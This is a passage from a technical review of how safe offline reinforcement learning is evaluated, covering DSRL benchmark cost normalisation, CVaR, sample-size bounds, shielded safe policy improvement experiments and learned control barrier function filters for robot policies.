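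Averaging over the limits can hide a failure at the strictest one. A policy that always has a cost of 34 has normalised costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.99, so the policy counts as safe. This probably happened with behaviour cloning, which imitates the whole dataset and ignores the limit. Its average normalised cost on the navigation task PointGoal1 is 0.95. If its cost was the same under all three limits, that cost was about 33, or 1.6 times the strictest limit.

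The scores also benefit from tuning that an offline user could not do. Liu and colleagues tuned the algorithms by running trained policies in the simulator, because they wanted to measure the best performance each algorithm could achieve. They note that tuning without access to a simulator is still an open research problem.

The criterion is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, point out that it tests the average cost of an episode, not safety in every state. Their method is stricter during training, when it treats a state as feasible if some policy starting there can satisfy the constraint at every future step. But they evaluate the method with the benchmark's protocol so that they can compare it with earlier ones. On CarGoal1, where a simulated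 car has to reach a series of goals, it has a normalised cost of 0.80 at a limit of 10, so the policy counts as safe with an average cost of 8 per episode.

A method's theory may add up costs differently from the benchmark. Brahmanage and Kumar prove a bound on expected discounted cost, whereas DSRL weights every step equally. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe event at step 300 counts 5 per cent as much as one at the start.

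### Why scores from different papers may not compare

Much of the difference between published scores comes from the choice of cost limit. Keswani and colleagues use a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other tasks, in each case half the strictest limit in the original protocol. On CarGoal1, plain behaviour cloning has a normalised cost of 0.33 in Liu and colleagues' results and 1.54 in Keswani and colleagues', so the same method on the same dataset is safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. The total costs are closer, at about 11 and 15. On the harder CarGoal2, the normalised costs are 1.05 and 3.30, but the total costs are about 36 and 33.

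Papers also differ in which tasks they include. Su and colleagues report that their method is safe on 35 of the 38 tasks at the original limits. Keswani and colleagues report that theirs is safe on every task they tested, but their main results cover only 26 tasks. The 12 missing tasks include two where Su and colleagues' method has about twice the allowed cost. An average for "Safety-Gymnasium" covers 21 tasks in the first paper and nine in the second.

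Some differences are only a matter of scale. In the earlier version of the benchmark paper, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) multiplied the normalised reward by 100, so a score of 54 there equals 0.54 in the 2024 version. They also defined normalised cost as (C + ε) / (κ + ε), with a small positive ε to avoid dividing by zero when the limit κ is zero. The 2024 version uses ε only when the limit is zero. Using it for other limits would move scores slightly towards 1 but never past it. When the limit is zero, the score depends heavily on ε. For example, a cost C of 2 gives a score of 3 if ε is 1, and 21 if ε is 0.1.

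The "±" after a score also needs checking. Liu and colleagues give the standard deviation over all 180 episodes, which combines differences between limits, seeds and episodes. Keswani and colleagues say they give the standard deviation across three training runs. But for several older methods, their standard deviations match those of Liu and colleagues to two decimal places, even though the averages differ widely. For CPQ on the CarButton1 task, the two papers give costs of 40.06 ± 5.71 and 9.66 ± 5.71. The most likely explanation is that the standard deviations were copied from the older table, in which case they don't describe the new experiments.

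### The worst one per cent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of only the worst outcomes. The 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst one per cent, so with 10,000 outcomes it is the average of the worst 100.

The result depends on what counts as an outcome. Consider two learning methods for a task in which success has a return of 1 and failure a return of 0:

- **A bad dataset.** One dataset in a hundred leads the first method to a policy that always fails. All other datasets lead to policies that always succeed.
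- **Bad luck in deployment.** Every dataset leads the second method to a policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred.

Both methods have an average return of 0.99. Suppose we train each on thousands of fresh datasets and record the expected return of each finished policy. The 1%-CVaR over these training runs is 0 for the first method and 0.99 for the second. Experiments on safe policy improvement typically use CVaR over training runs, because the goal is to avoid ending up with a bad policy.

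If we compute the 1%-CVaR over the episodes of a single finished policy, it is 1 for 99 out of 100 policies from the first method and 0 for every policy from the second. If we instead pool the episodes of all policies, it is 0 for both methods, and we can no longer tell whether a bad dataset or bad luck caused the result. A paper that reports CVaR therefore has to state what it sorted, such as the episodes of one policy or the pooled episodes of all policies.

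CVaR averages the worst outcomes, so it can understate very rare disasters. If one episode in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, catastrophes make up only a hundredth of the worst 1% of episodes. CVaR also needs a lot of data. One per cent of DSRL's 180 episodes is fewer than two episodes, and three training runs are far too few to estimate a 1%-CVaR across runs.

### Measures of the shield itself

The size of the certified safe set is the number of states or state-action pairs that the shield classifies as safe. In continuous problems, it is usually the volume of the safe region. A very small set suggests that the shield is overcautious. For example, the absolute shield for the frozen lake certifies only four of the 11 squares from which a player can move.

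A large set is harder to interpret, because raising the threshold θ enlarges it by accepting more risk, and a shield based on plain counting may certify more actions than one based on intervals. The size of the set doesn't show whether the certificates are correct. It is also a measure that weights every state equally, even if the agent spends nearly all its time in a few of them. When a neural network classifies states as safe, as in the method of Keswani and colleagues, the set is only an estimate and doesn't certify safety.

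The intervention rate is the share of time steps at which the shield changes or blocks the agent's chosen action. A rate of zero could mean that the policy is safe or that the shield fails to detect unsafe actions, while a high rate could mean that the policy is unsafe or that the shield is too conservative. For continuous actions, the rate also counts a tiny steering correction the same as an emergency stop, so evaluators should report the size of the corrections as well.

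What counts as an intervention can be unclear. Keswani and colleagues' method samples several candidate actions, discards those that a network classifies as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. The intervention rate will be higher if we count every step at which the method discards a candidate than if we count only the steps at which it discards the one it would otherwise have chosen.

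### Episodes, seeds and datasets

A test without any violations still leaves room for a substantial violation rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
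| 50 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The bound is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

Small tests are just as unreliable for average cost when the cost comes from rare events. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 12 per cent of its episodes and 0 in the rest. Its true average cost is 12, above a limit of 10. But it has a 56 per cent chance of passing a test of 20 episodes, because it passes if at most two of them have a cost of 100.

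More episodes solve this problem for a single policy. They don't show what would have happened if training had started from another seed or used another dataset. Suppose an experiment uses D datasets, trains with S seeds on each, and runs every finished policy for E episodes. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_data / D + σ²_seed / DS + σ²_episode / DSE

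where the three σ² terms are the variances due to datasets, seeds and episodes. Increasing E shrinks only the last term. For example, let the standard deviation of normalised cost be 0.5 between seeds and 1 between episodes. On a single dataset, three seeds with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 0.32, leaving aside the variation between datasets. Running 2,000 episodes per seed only reduces this to 0.29. Ten seeds with six episodes each use the original total of 60 episodes and reduce it to 0.20.

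Whether a method looks safe can depend on the random seed. On CarGoal2, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.65 ± 1.10 over three training runs, which counts as safe because the average is below the limit of 1. Since costs can't be negative, three runs can have this average and standard deviation only if one had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, and the other two had almost none. A user who trains the method once could therefore get an unsafe policy.

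The zero-violation formula also applies to training runs. If all three of three runs produce a safe policy, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of runs that produce an unsafe one is 63 per cent, however many episodes each policy completed. For a single dataset, n is 1 and the bound is 95 per cent.

DSRL supplies one dataset per task. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but a single dataset can't show how much a result depends on the particular data collected. Liu and colleagues also provide filters that remove or alter some of the runs, and their experiments with these filters suggest that results depend heavily on the data. Most algorithms had lower costs when they had more data. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, removing runs that combined high reward with low cost usually led to policies with higher costs. But the filtered datasets for each task all come from the same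 original, so they share its gaps.

Variation between datasets is the most important source of uncertainty for a shield computed from data. Galesloot and colleagues guarantee that at most 10 per cent of datasets lead to a faulty shield. Confirming this by experiment would take at least 29 independent datasets, and 29 would be enough only if every one produced a faultless shield. This is impractical with hospital records, but researchers can easily generate thousands of datasets for a small simulated problem.

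## What happens when policy improvement is shielded in small, fully known environments?

Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield in four simulated problems and repeated every experiment 1,000 times, each time with a new dataset. They knew the true transition probabilities, so they could compute each trained policy's expected return exactly. The shielded policies generally had higher returns than the unshielded ones, especially when data were scarce. The researchers inferred safety from the return and didn't report how often the policies failed, so it's harder to say how much safer the shielded policies were.

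The shield works inside algorithms for safe policy improvement (SPI). These algorithms start from a policy that is already in use, the baseline policy, and a dataset that it produced. They look for a new policy that satisfies

P( ρ(new) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ρ is the expected discounted return, ζ is the largest acceptable loss, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger one. "Safe" refers only to the return here. If the baseline policy often falls into holes, a new policy that falls just as often can still meet the requirement.

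### SPIBB copies the baseline where data are scarce

The simplest offline method estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then picks the policy with the highest return on the estimated model. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) tested this method 100,000 times on a five-by-five grid. The resulting policies were better than the baseline policy on average, but catastrophic ones were fairly common, even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky outcome could make a bad action look excellent.

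Their remedy is SPIBB, short for "SPI with baseline bootstrapping". The user chooses a count N∧, and the algorithm applies two rules in every state:

1. Each action with N∧ records or fewer keeps its baseline probability.
2. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with more than N∧ records.

The algorithm then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the update until the policy stops changing. A rarely recorded action can no longer become more probable just because its recorded outcomes happened to be good.

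Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB meets the SPI requirement with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − Δ

where V_max bounds the size of the expected return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Δ is the new policy's improvement over the baseline on the estimated model.

This bound is useful only with enormous datasets. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, applied it, without Δ, to *Wet Chicken*, a river problem with 25 states and returns between 0 and 80. They calculated that limiting the loss to 8 with 95 per cent confidence would require an N∧ of 1,832,114. (That number matches their formula with δ = 0.95, but the δ = 0.05 they intended gives about 2.07 million.) They used N∧ = 7 to get good performance, and at that setting the formula allows a loss of more than 4,000.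 SPIBB is therefore a sensible rule of thumb at practical settings, but its guarantee there is not meaningful.

### Adding the shield

Galesloot and colleagues begin by removing the blocked actions from the baseline policy and sharing their probability equally among the allowed ones. If B(s) is the baseline's total probability of blocked actions in state s, and n(s) is the number of allowed actions, the shielded baseline is

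π_shielded(a | s) = π_b(a | s) + B(s) / n(s) for allowed actions, and 0 for blocked ones.

They then run SPIBB with this policy as the baseline and treat every blocked action as if it had too few records. A blocked action therefore keeps its probability of zero, however good it looks in the data. The remaining probability goes to the best allowed action with enough records.

In the following invented example, the dataset contains 20 visits to a state, N∧ is 3, and the shield blocks "right".

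| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Shielded baseline | Shielded SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right (blocked) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Left | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the shield, SPIBB moves nearly all the probability to "right". With it, most goes to "down".

In the example, shielding also has the side effect of doubling the probability of "left" from 0.1 to 0.2, even though "left" has only two records. The increase comes from the probability taken from "right", which is shared among the other actions. SPIBB is designed to prevent such increases for rarely recorded actions. In the experiments, the shielded baseline can even give a positive probability to an action that never appears among a state's records. Galesloot and colleagues estimate the baseline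 policy from the data, so such an action has an estimated probability of zero before shielding.

The shielded algorithm also aims to roughly match or beat the shielded baseline instead of the original one, and the shielded baseline can be worse. For example, if the shield blocks every route to the goal, a policy that never reaches the goal can count as a safe improvement.

### DUIPI penalises uncertain actions

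The second algorithm in the experiments is DUIPI ("diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration"). It lowers the estimated value of each action according to how uncertain the estimate is:

U(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ν · √Var(Q(s, a))

Q is the estimated return after taking action a in state s, and ν sets the size of the penalty. DUIPI calculates the variance by passing the uncertainty about transitions and rewards through the value calculation, ignoring correlations between different states and actions. It then gradually shifts probability towards the action with the highest U. The shielded version sets U to minus infinity for blocked actions and starts from the shielded baseline.

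If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value exceeds U with probability F(ν), where F is the standard normal distribution function. (Both papers print this as 1 − F, which would mean that a larger penalty lowers the confidence.) A ν of 2.33 gives 99 per cent confidence, while 0.1 gives 54 per cent.

Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI sometimes chose actions with no records, which they call "highly dangerous". They added a rule that sets the probability of such actions to zero where possible, and performance improved strongly. Galesloot and colleagues built on this code, but their description of DUIPI doesn't mention the rule. If they left it out, part of the shield's benefit could come from blocking actions that this much simpler rule would also block.

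### Four test problems

*Random MDPs* generates a new problem for every repetition. Each of its 50 states offers four actions, and each action can lead to four states with random probabilities. The original version had no unsafe states, so Galesloot and colleagues added five traps. The agent has to reach a goal without entering a trap.

In *Wet Chicken*, a boat on a five-by-five stretch of river earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall. If it goes over, it receives a large penalty and starts again upstream. *Frozen Lake* is an eight-by-eight version of the lake described earlier, with a penalty for falling into a hole.

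The original SPI test problems are small, so Galesloot and colleagues also built a simplified *Pac-Man*. The player crosses a seven-by-seven maze to reach a goal while two ghosts move at random. A state consists of three positions, which gives 49³ = 117,649 states.

The discount factor γ is 0.95 throughout, and the error allowed for the shield's intervals is 0.1. The other settings are:

| Environment | States | Actions | N∧ | ν | θ | κ | Prior α | ε |
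|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random MDPs* | 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |
| *Wet Chicken* | 26 | 5 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 or 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| *Frozen Lake* | 64 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.5 |
| *Pac-Man* | 118,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |

The paper gives two values of κ for *Wet Chicken* and is also inconsistent about the size of *Random MDPs*. One passage gives 100 states, while both tables of settings and the appendix give 50.

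The last column is also puzzling. According to the paper, the baseline policy follows a heuristic with weight ε and acts at random with weight 1 − ε, which would make the *Wet Chicken* baseline 95 per cent random. Scholl and colleagues instead define ε as the random share, and Galesloot and colleagues may have done the same in their code. The definition matters because a shield has much more to correct in a policy that is almost entirely random. In the version of *Wet Chicken* used by Scholl and colleagues, which has no penalty for going over the waterfall, a completely random policy has a return of 20.7, a baseline that is 10 per cent random has 29.8, and the best policy has 43.1.

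Some of the settings also make the unshielded algorithms less cautious than in earlier work. On *Random MDPs*, Galesloot and colleagues use N∧ = 3. Laroche and colleagues used 10, as did Scholl and colleagues after searching for the best setting, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports 10 as the best compromise. For DUIPI on *Wet Chicken*, Galesloot and colleagues use a penalty weight ν that is a tenth of the one Scholl and colleagues selected. The new traps and penalties may justify different values, but Galesloot and colleagues don't explain the choice. Laroche and colleagues found that a variant of SPIBB became slightly unsafe on *Random MDPs* when N∧ was too low, so part of the shield's advantage could come from compensating for a low N∧.

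Stronger algorithms also exist. In the comparison by Scholl and colleagues, the original SPIBB algorithms performed worst among those that restrict the policy, and DUIPI had trouble estimating the variance on *Wet Chicken*. The best performer in the SPIBB family was an algorithm that limits how far the policy may move towards uncertain actions but does not forbid such moves. Nobody appears to have tested whether a shield would help that algorithm as much.

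### Results

Galesloot and colleagues show their results only as curves, so the effect sizes are known only roughly. They measure dataset size in recorded runs, or in single transitions for *Wet Chicken*, whose episodes never end. For each dataset size, they report the average return over 1,000 repetitions and the 1%-CVaR, which here is the average return of the ten worst repetitions.

With small datasets, the shielded versions of both algorithms did better on average and in the worst runs, and they needed less data to reach a given level of performance. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions mostly performed similarly. The shield therefore did not prevent the algorithms from learning near-optimal policies in these problems, although it could in others where the best policy takes risks that the shield blocks.

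The test problems partly explain the convergence. All four penalise failure, so an algorithm with enough data can learn to avoid unsafe states from the reward alone. A shield could have a lasting effect if the reward favoured risky behaviour.

Shielding improved the worst runs more than the average ones. Galesloot and colleagues cut off the vertical axes of their main plots at −5 for *Frozen Lake*, −4 for *Random MDPs* and −60 for *Wet Chicken* because some 1%-CVaR values were very low. They write that the shielded algorithms almost never produced a policy with a negative return on *Frozen Lake*, so the values below −5 must come mainly from the unshielded algorithms.

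Shielding had the largest effect in *Pac-Man*. At every dataset size tested, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, so the two versions never converged.

It isn't obvious how the shield achieves this. If each ghost can move in four directions, the problem has up to 7.5 million transitions, and an action needs about ten records before its margin of error drops below 1. With fewer records, the worst case is close to a game in which the ghosts always make the most dangerous move. In states where the ghosts could then force a collision, the fallback allows every action, as it does on the frozen lake without data. In other states, the shield can identify safe moves from the list of possible transitions alone. The gain depends on how many visited states are of each kind, which the paper doesn't report.

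On *Frozen Lake*, the shielded algorithms learned cautious policies from small datasets, with returns just above zero. Galesloot and colleagues say that these policies avoid the holes but don't reach the goal. The policies probably do reach the goal, but rarely or very late, because a policy that never reached the goal or a hole would have a return of exactly zero if only those carry rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward after 100 moves counts for only 0.6 per cent of its full value. With small datasets, the unshielded algorithms' policies failed to reach the goal and fell into holes.

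The worst-run results are less precise than the averages. Galesloot and colleagues calculate each 1%-CVaR by averaging the ten worst runs, while Scholl and colleagues averaged 100 and Laroche and colleagues 1,000. If one dataset in a thousand led to a disastrous policy, an experiment with 1,000 runs would have a 37 per cent chance of including no such dataset.

On *Random MDPs*, the results of the ten worst runs may also reflect the problems more than the datasets. Each repetition uses a new problem, and some problems have no safe route to the goal. Scholl and colleagues therefore rescaled every return so that the baseline scored 0 and the best policy 1. Galesloot and colleagues report unscaled returns, so a run can be among the worst just because its problem was hard.

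### Some of the gain comes without learning

The plots also include the shielded baseline, which is the old policy with the blocked actions removed and no optimisation for reward. If it performs much better than the original baseline, that part of the gain doesn't depend on policy improvement.

When data are very scarce, this must explain nearly all of the gain for SPIBB. Suppose no action in any state has more than N∧ records. SPIBB then returns the estimated baseline unchanged, and shielded SPIBB returns the shielded baseline. Any difference between them comes from removing the blocked actions. As the data grow, both algorithms begin to improve on their starting points, and the difference becomes

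[ρ(shielded baseline) − ρ(baseline)] + [gain from learning with the shield] − [gain from learning without it]

The results on *Random MDPs* fit this account. With the smallest datasets, the shielded algorithms and the shielded baseline all had returns slightly below zero.

The method for estimating the baseline gives unshielded SPIBB a worse starting point. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the baseline picks actions at random in any state missing from the data. Unshielded SPIBB then acts at random there too, even if the real baseline acted safely. This could be a serious handicap in *Pac-Man*, where a small dataset misses most of the 118,000 states. Shielded SPIBB also picks at random in such states, but only among the actions the shield allows.

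In some of the problems, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues attribute this to the fixed threshold θ, which lets more actions pass as the intervals narrow. The shielded baseline doesn't account for reward, so it takes some of these newly allowed risks.

The shielded baseline did better with small datasets, when wide intervals made the shield block actions that θ = 0.2 would permit if the true probabilities were known. Some of the protection therefore came from the width of the intervals. With unlimited data, the intervals would shrink to the true probabilities, and the shield would block exactly the actions that are unsafe at the chosen θ. A lower threshold might provide the same protection when data are plentiful.

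Galesloot and colleagues don't say how they found the values of θ that suit small datasets. If they did so by comparing returns on the true model, they used information an offline user would not have, and the results with small datasets are somewhat optimistic.

### The shield uses extra information

In these experiments, the shielded algorithms have safety information that the unshielded ones lack: a list of unsafe and target states and a graph of possible transitions. Unshielded SPIBB treats any transition missing from the data as impossible, so it can't account for a fall that was never recorded. The version of DUIPI tested doesn't rule out such a fall, because its prior gives unrecorded transitions some probability.

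In *Random MDPs*, if the four possible outcomes of each action are a random selection from the 50 states, about 35 per cent of actions can lead directly to one of the five traps. The graph and the list of traps are very useful here because they identify all such actions before anyone collects data. A user could block these actions without estimating any probabilities, although this would sometimes leave no action available.

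The advantage is legitimate if the user has such information. A designer may well know which squares of a maze are adjacent and that ghosts are dangerous. But the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the intervals and how much from the graph. Separating the two would require comparing methods that all receive the same information.

### A positive return does not show that a policy is safe

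Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by the sign of the return. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in their test problems, so they correctly argue that a policy with a negative expected return must sometimes enter an unsafe state. They also report that the average return of the shielded algorithms stayed above zero in three of the four problems, and treat this as evidence of safer behaviour.

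A positive expected return doesn't show that a policy avoids failure, because rewards from successful runs can outweigh the penalties from failures. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into a hole gives a reward of −5. Without discounting, a policy that always ends at the goal or in a hole has a positive expected return as long as it falls into a hole in fewer than one in six episodes.

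Discounting weakens the connection further, because it shrinks the penalty for late failures. Let half of the episodes reach the goal after 20 moves and the other half end in a hole after 80 moves. With γ = 0.95 and the same rewards, the expected return is

0.5 × 0.95²⁰ − 0.5 × 5 × 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.14

This policy fails half the time and still has a positive return. A return close to zero doesn't show that a policy is safe either, since the agent could wander for a long time and then always fall.

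*Wet Chicken* is an example from the experiments. In the version that Scholl and colleagues describe, even the strongest backward stroke leaves at least a one-in-seven chance, everywhere on the river, that the current carries the boat a square closer to the waterfall. Every other action is riskier. A few unlucky moves in a row can take the boat over the edge, so this eventually happens under every policy. Yet the shielded algorithms had positive average returns.

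The safety specification for *Wet Chicken* is also a poor fit for the task. It requires the boat to reach the squares next to the waterfall without going over first. Arriving there meets the requirement, even though the boat then has at least a one-in-seven chance of going over on the next move. The paper doesn't explain what the shield does in these squares. If the shield treats the requirement as already met, it allows every action in the most dangerous part of the river.

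Galesloot and colleagues had the true model and a program that computes the probability of meeting a reach-avoid specification, so they could have measured safety directly by calculating each finished policy's probability of failure. They could also have tested their main theorem by counting how many of the 1,000 shields allowed an action that was not truly θ-safe.

In a later study, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of shield to agents that learn online and recomputed it as new data arrived. They measured failure separately from reward, using a model checker to calculate the probability that each final policy produces an unsafe episode, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

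In the *crossroads* problem used by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step. The unshielded agent earned 9.57 and failed in 40.1 per cent of episodes. With the standard version of the shield, the agent earned 5.12 and failed in 0.0 per cent. In another problem, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The unshielded agent earned 30.35 and failed in 99.2 per cent of episodes, while the shielded agent earned 8.27 and failed in about 4 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues penalised violations during training but left the penalties out of the rewards they plotted, so these returns are not directly comparable with those in the offline experiments. They do show that a policy can earn a high task reward while failing in almost every episode.

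The shield didn't always make the policy safer. In an aircraft collision avoidance problem, some shields based on the worst case led to riskier final policies than shields based on the best case. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found an imperfect route and collected many records of it. These records narrowed the route's intervals, which made it look safer than alternatives with few records, so the shield kept the agent on it. Something similar could happen offline if the behaviour policy often takes risky actions and the dataset contains little evidence about safer ones.

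Brorholt and colleagues also recorded how often the shield had to use its fallback because no action met the threshold. After 1,000 episodes, before the first update, the worst-case shields relied mainly on the fallback. In most problems this changed after one or two updates, but the estimates of shields with Hoeffding intervals were sometimes still too imprecise. The offline experiments use Hoeffding intervals throughout, and their largest gains come from the smallest datasets. The fallback may therefore have determined much of the shield's behaviour in those cases, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

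## What happens when a learned safety filter corrects a neural network policy?

The shield of Galesloot and colleagues is a table of the allowed actions in each state. Such a table cannot be written for a robot whose joints accept any torque between −1 and 1. Designers of such robots usually train a neural network policy first, called the nominal policy, and then attach a safety filter, a post-shield that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Filters learned from fixed datasets have had mixed results. On one benchmark task, one filter cut the average cost of five nominal policies by 60 per cent, and another more than tripled it.

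### Barrier functions and the nearest safe action

A control barrier function B gives every state a number, positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if B does not fall too fast. The closer B is to zero, the slower it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

Consider a robot that rolls towards a wall and whose speed can be set directly. Let B be the distance to the wall in metres, and suppose the filter lets B fall by at most B metres per second. Two metres from the wall, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s. If the nominal policy outputs 3 m/s, the filter reduces this to 2 m/s, and if it outputs 1 m/s, the filter changes nothing. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so the robot never hits the wall.

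A valid barrier for a car has to account for speed as well as distance, because a car one metre from a wall at full speed can't stop in time. With a top deceleration of a, the car needs v²/2a metres to stop from speed v, so one valid barrier is B = distance − v²/2a, which becomes negative as soon as a crash is unavoidable. The region where B is positive plays the same role as the winning region of an exact shield.

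In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every time step:

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² over the possible actions u

subject to ∇B(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here f(x) describes how the state changes by itself, and g(x) describes how the action changes it. The state moves in the direction f(x) + g(x)u, so the first term of the constraint is the rate at which B changes. The function κ sets how fast B may fall, and in the wall example κ(B) = B. The constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve about a thousand times a second. If B is a valid barrier, f and g are correct, and the system starts in the safe region, a theorem guarantees that it stays there.

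### Three ways to learn a barrier from a dataset

Experts can derive barriers by hand for simple systems, but existing exact methods don't scale beyond a few state variables. Researchers therefore train one neural network to act as the barrier B and another to estimate f and g.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, start from a dataset that contains only safe behaviour. Training their barrier, the iDBF, also requires examples of unsafe states, so they generate them. They first train a behaviour cloning (BC) model that gives each action a probability density. At each recorded state they then draw random actions, keep those with a density below a threshold, and use the learned dynamics to predict the state each would lead to one step later. They label those predicted states unsafe, so "unsafe" in effect means unlike the data.

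Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data*, use a dataset with both safe and unsafe states, which the user has to label. Their conservative barrier, the CCBF, has a training loss with several ordinary terms. These make B positive at safe states, negative at unsafe ones, and consistent with the barrier condition along the recorded runs. One more term makes the barrier conservative:

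L_c = (w_c / |X_safe|) · Σ over x in X_safe of τ · ln Σ over v in V_x of exp( B(x′_v) / τ )

X_safe is the set of recorded safe states, and w_c sets the weight of the term. V_x contains some random actions and the action recorded at x, and x′_v is the state that the learned dynamics predict after action v. The inner expression is a smooth version of the maximum, so training pushes down hardest on the highest barrier values near the data. If three predicted states have values of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 and τ is 0.5, they receive 54, 30 and 16 per cent of the downward push. The ordinary terms keep up the values of recorded safe states, so the values that fall are mainly those of unrecorded states. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Unlike the iDBF, the CCBF lowers the values of unfamiliar states without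 labelling them unsafe.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, take the future into account. They assume a known safety margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to an obstacle or the speed limit minus the current speed, which is negative in states that count as failures. Their "value-guided" barrier follows the recursion

B(x_t) = min{ ℓ(x_t), max over u of B(x_{t+1}) }

B is therefore the smallest margin from now on if the agent acts as well as it can. If a vehicle is one metre from an obstacle and its best path passes 0.3 metres from the obstacle, B is 0.3. If every path ends in a collision, B is negative.

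The maximum is a problem offline, because it includes actions the dataset doesn't contain. Tayal and colleagues use only recorded transitions from x to x′ and replace the maximum with an uneven penalty on errors:

target = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ · min{ ℓ(x), B(x′) }

loss = |τ − 1(target < B(x))| · (target − B(x))²

The discount factor γ is 0.99 and prevents trivial solutions. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, the penalty for an estimate that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. If half the recorded continuations from a state have a target of 1 and half have a target of 0, the best estimate is 0.9, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5.

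This is reasonable if the good continuations resulted from good actions, since the agent can choose those actions again. If they resulted from luck, the barrier is too optimistic. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that values of τ near 1 are fragile when outcomes are partly random. The interval shields for small problems err on the side of pessimism, because they assume the worst outcome the data allow.

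### Five policies and three filters on two speed-limit tasks

Tabbara and Sibai tested the CCBF, the iDBF and a plain neural barrier, which is the CCBF without the conservative term. They combined each filter with several nominal policies and also ran each learned policy without a filter. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, from May 2025, which they revised and retitled that September.

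Two of the tasks, Swimmer and Hopper, come from the DSRL benchmark. The simulated robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The nominal policies come from BC, BC-Safe (which imitates only the safe runs in the dataset), and COptiDICE, BEAR-Lag and BCQ-Lag, which train a policy under a cost limit. The cost limit is 20, so a normalised cost of 1 means 20 steps above the speed limit per episode. Each filtered score is an average over three separately trained barriers, with 20 runs each.

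| Normalised cost | No filter | Plain neural barrier | CCBF | iDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swimmer:** BC | 2.26 | 5.05 | 0.94 | 3.80 |
| BC-Safe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| COptiDICE | 1.65 | 1.40 | 0.19 | 11.75 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| BCQ-Lag | 2.82 | 4.69 | 1.40 | 9.38 |
| Average cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Average normalised reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
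| **Hopper:** BC | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 4.71 |
| BC-Safe | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| COptiDICE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.81 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.09 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 3.82 |
| Average cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |
| Average normalised reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On Swimmer, the CCBF reduced the cost of all five policies and brought two, BC and COptiDICE, under the limit. The average reward hardly changed. BC was only just under the limit, with a normalised cost of 0.94 ± 0.18. If the "±" is the standard deviation across the three barriers, at least one barrier must have left BC above the limit.

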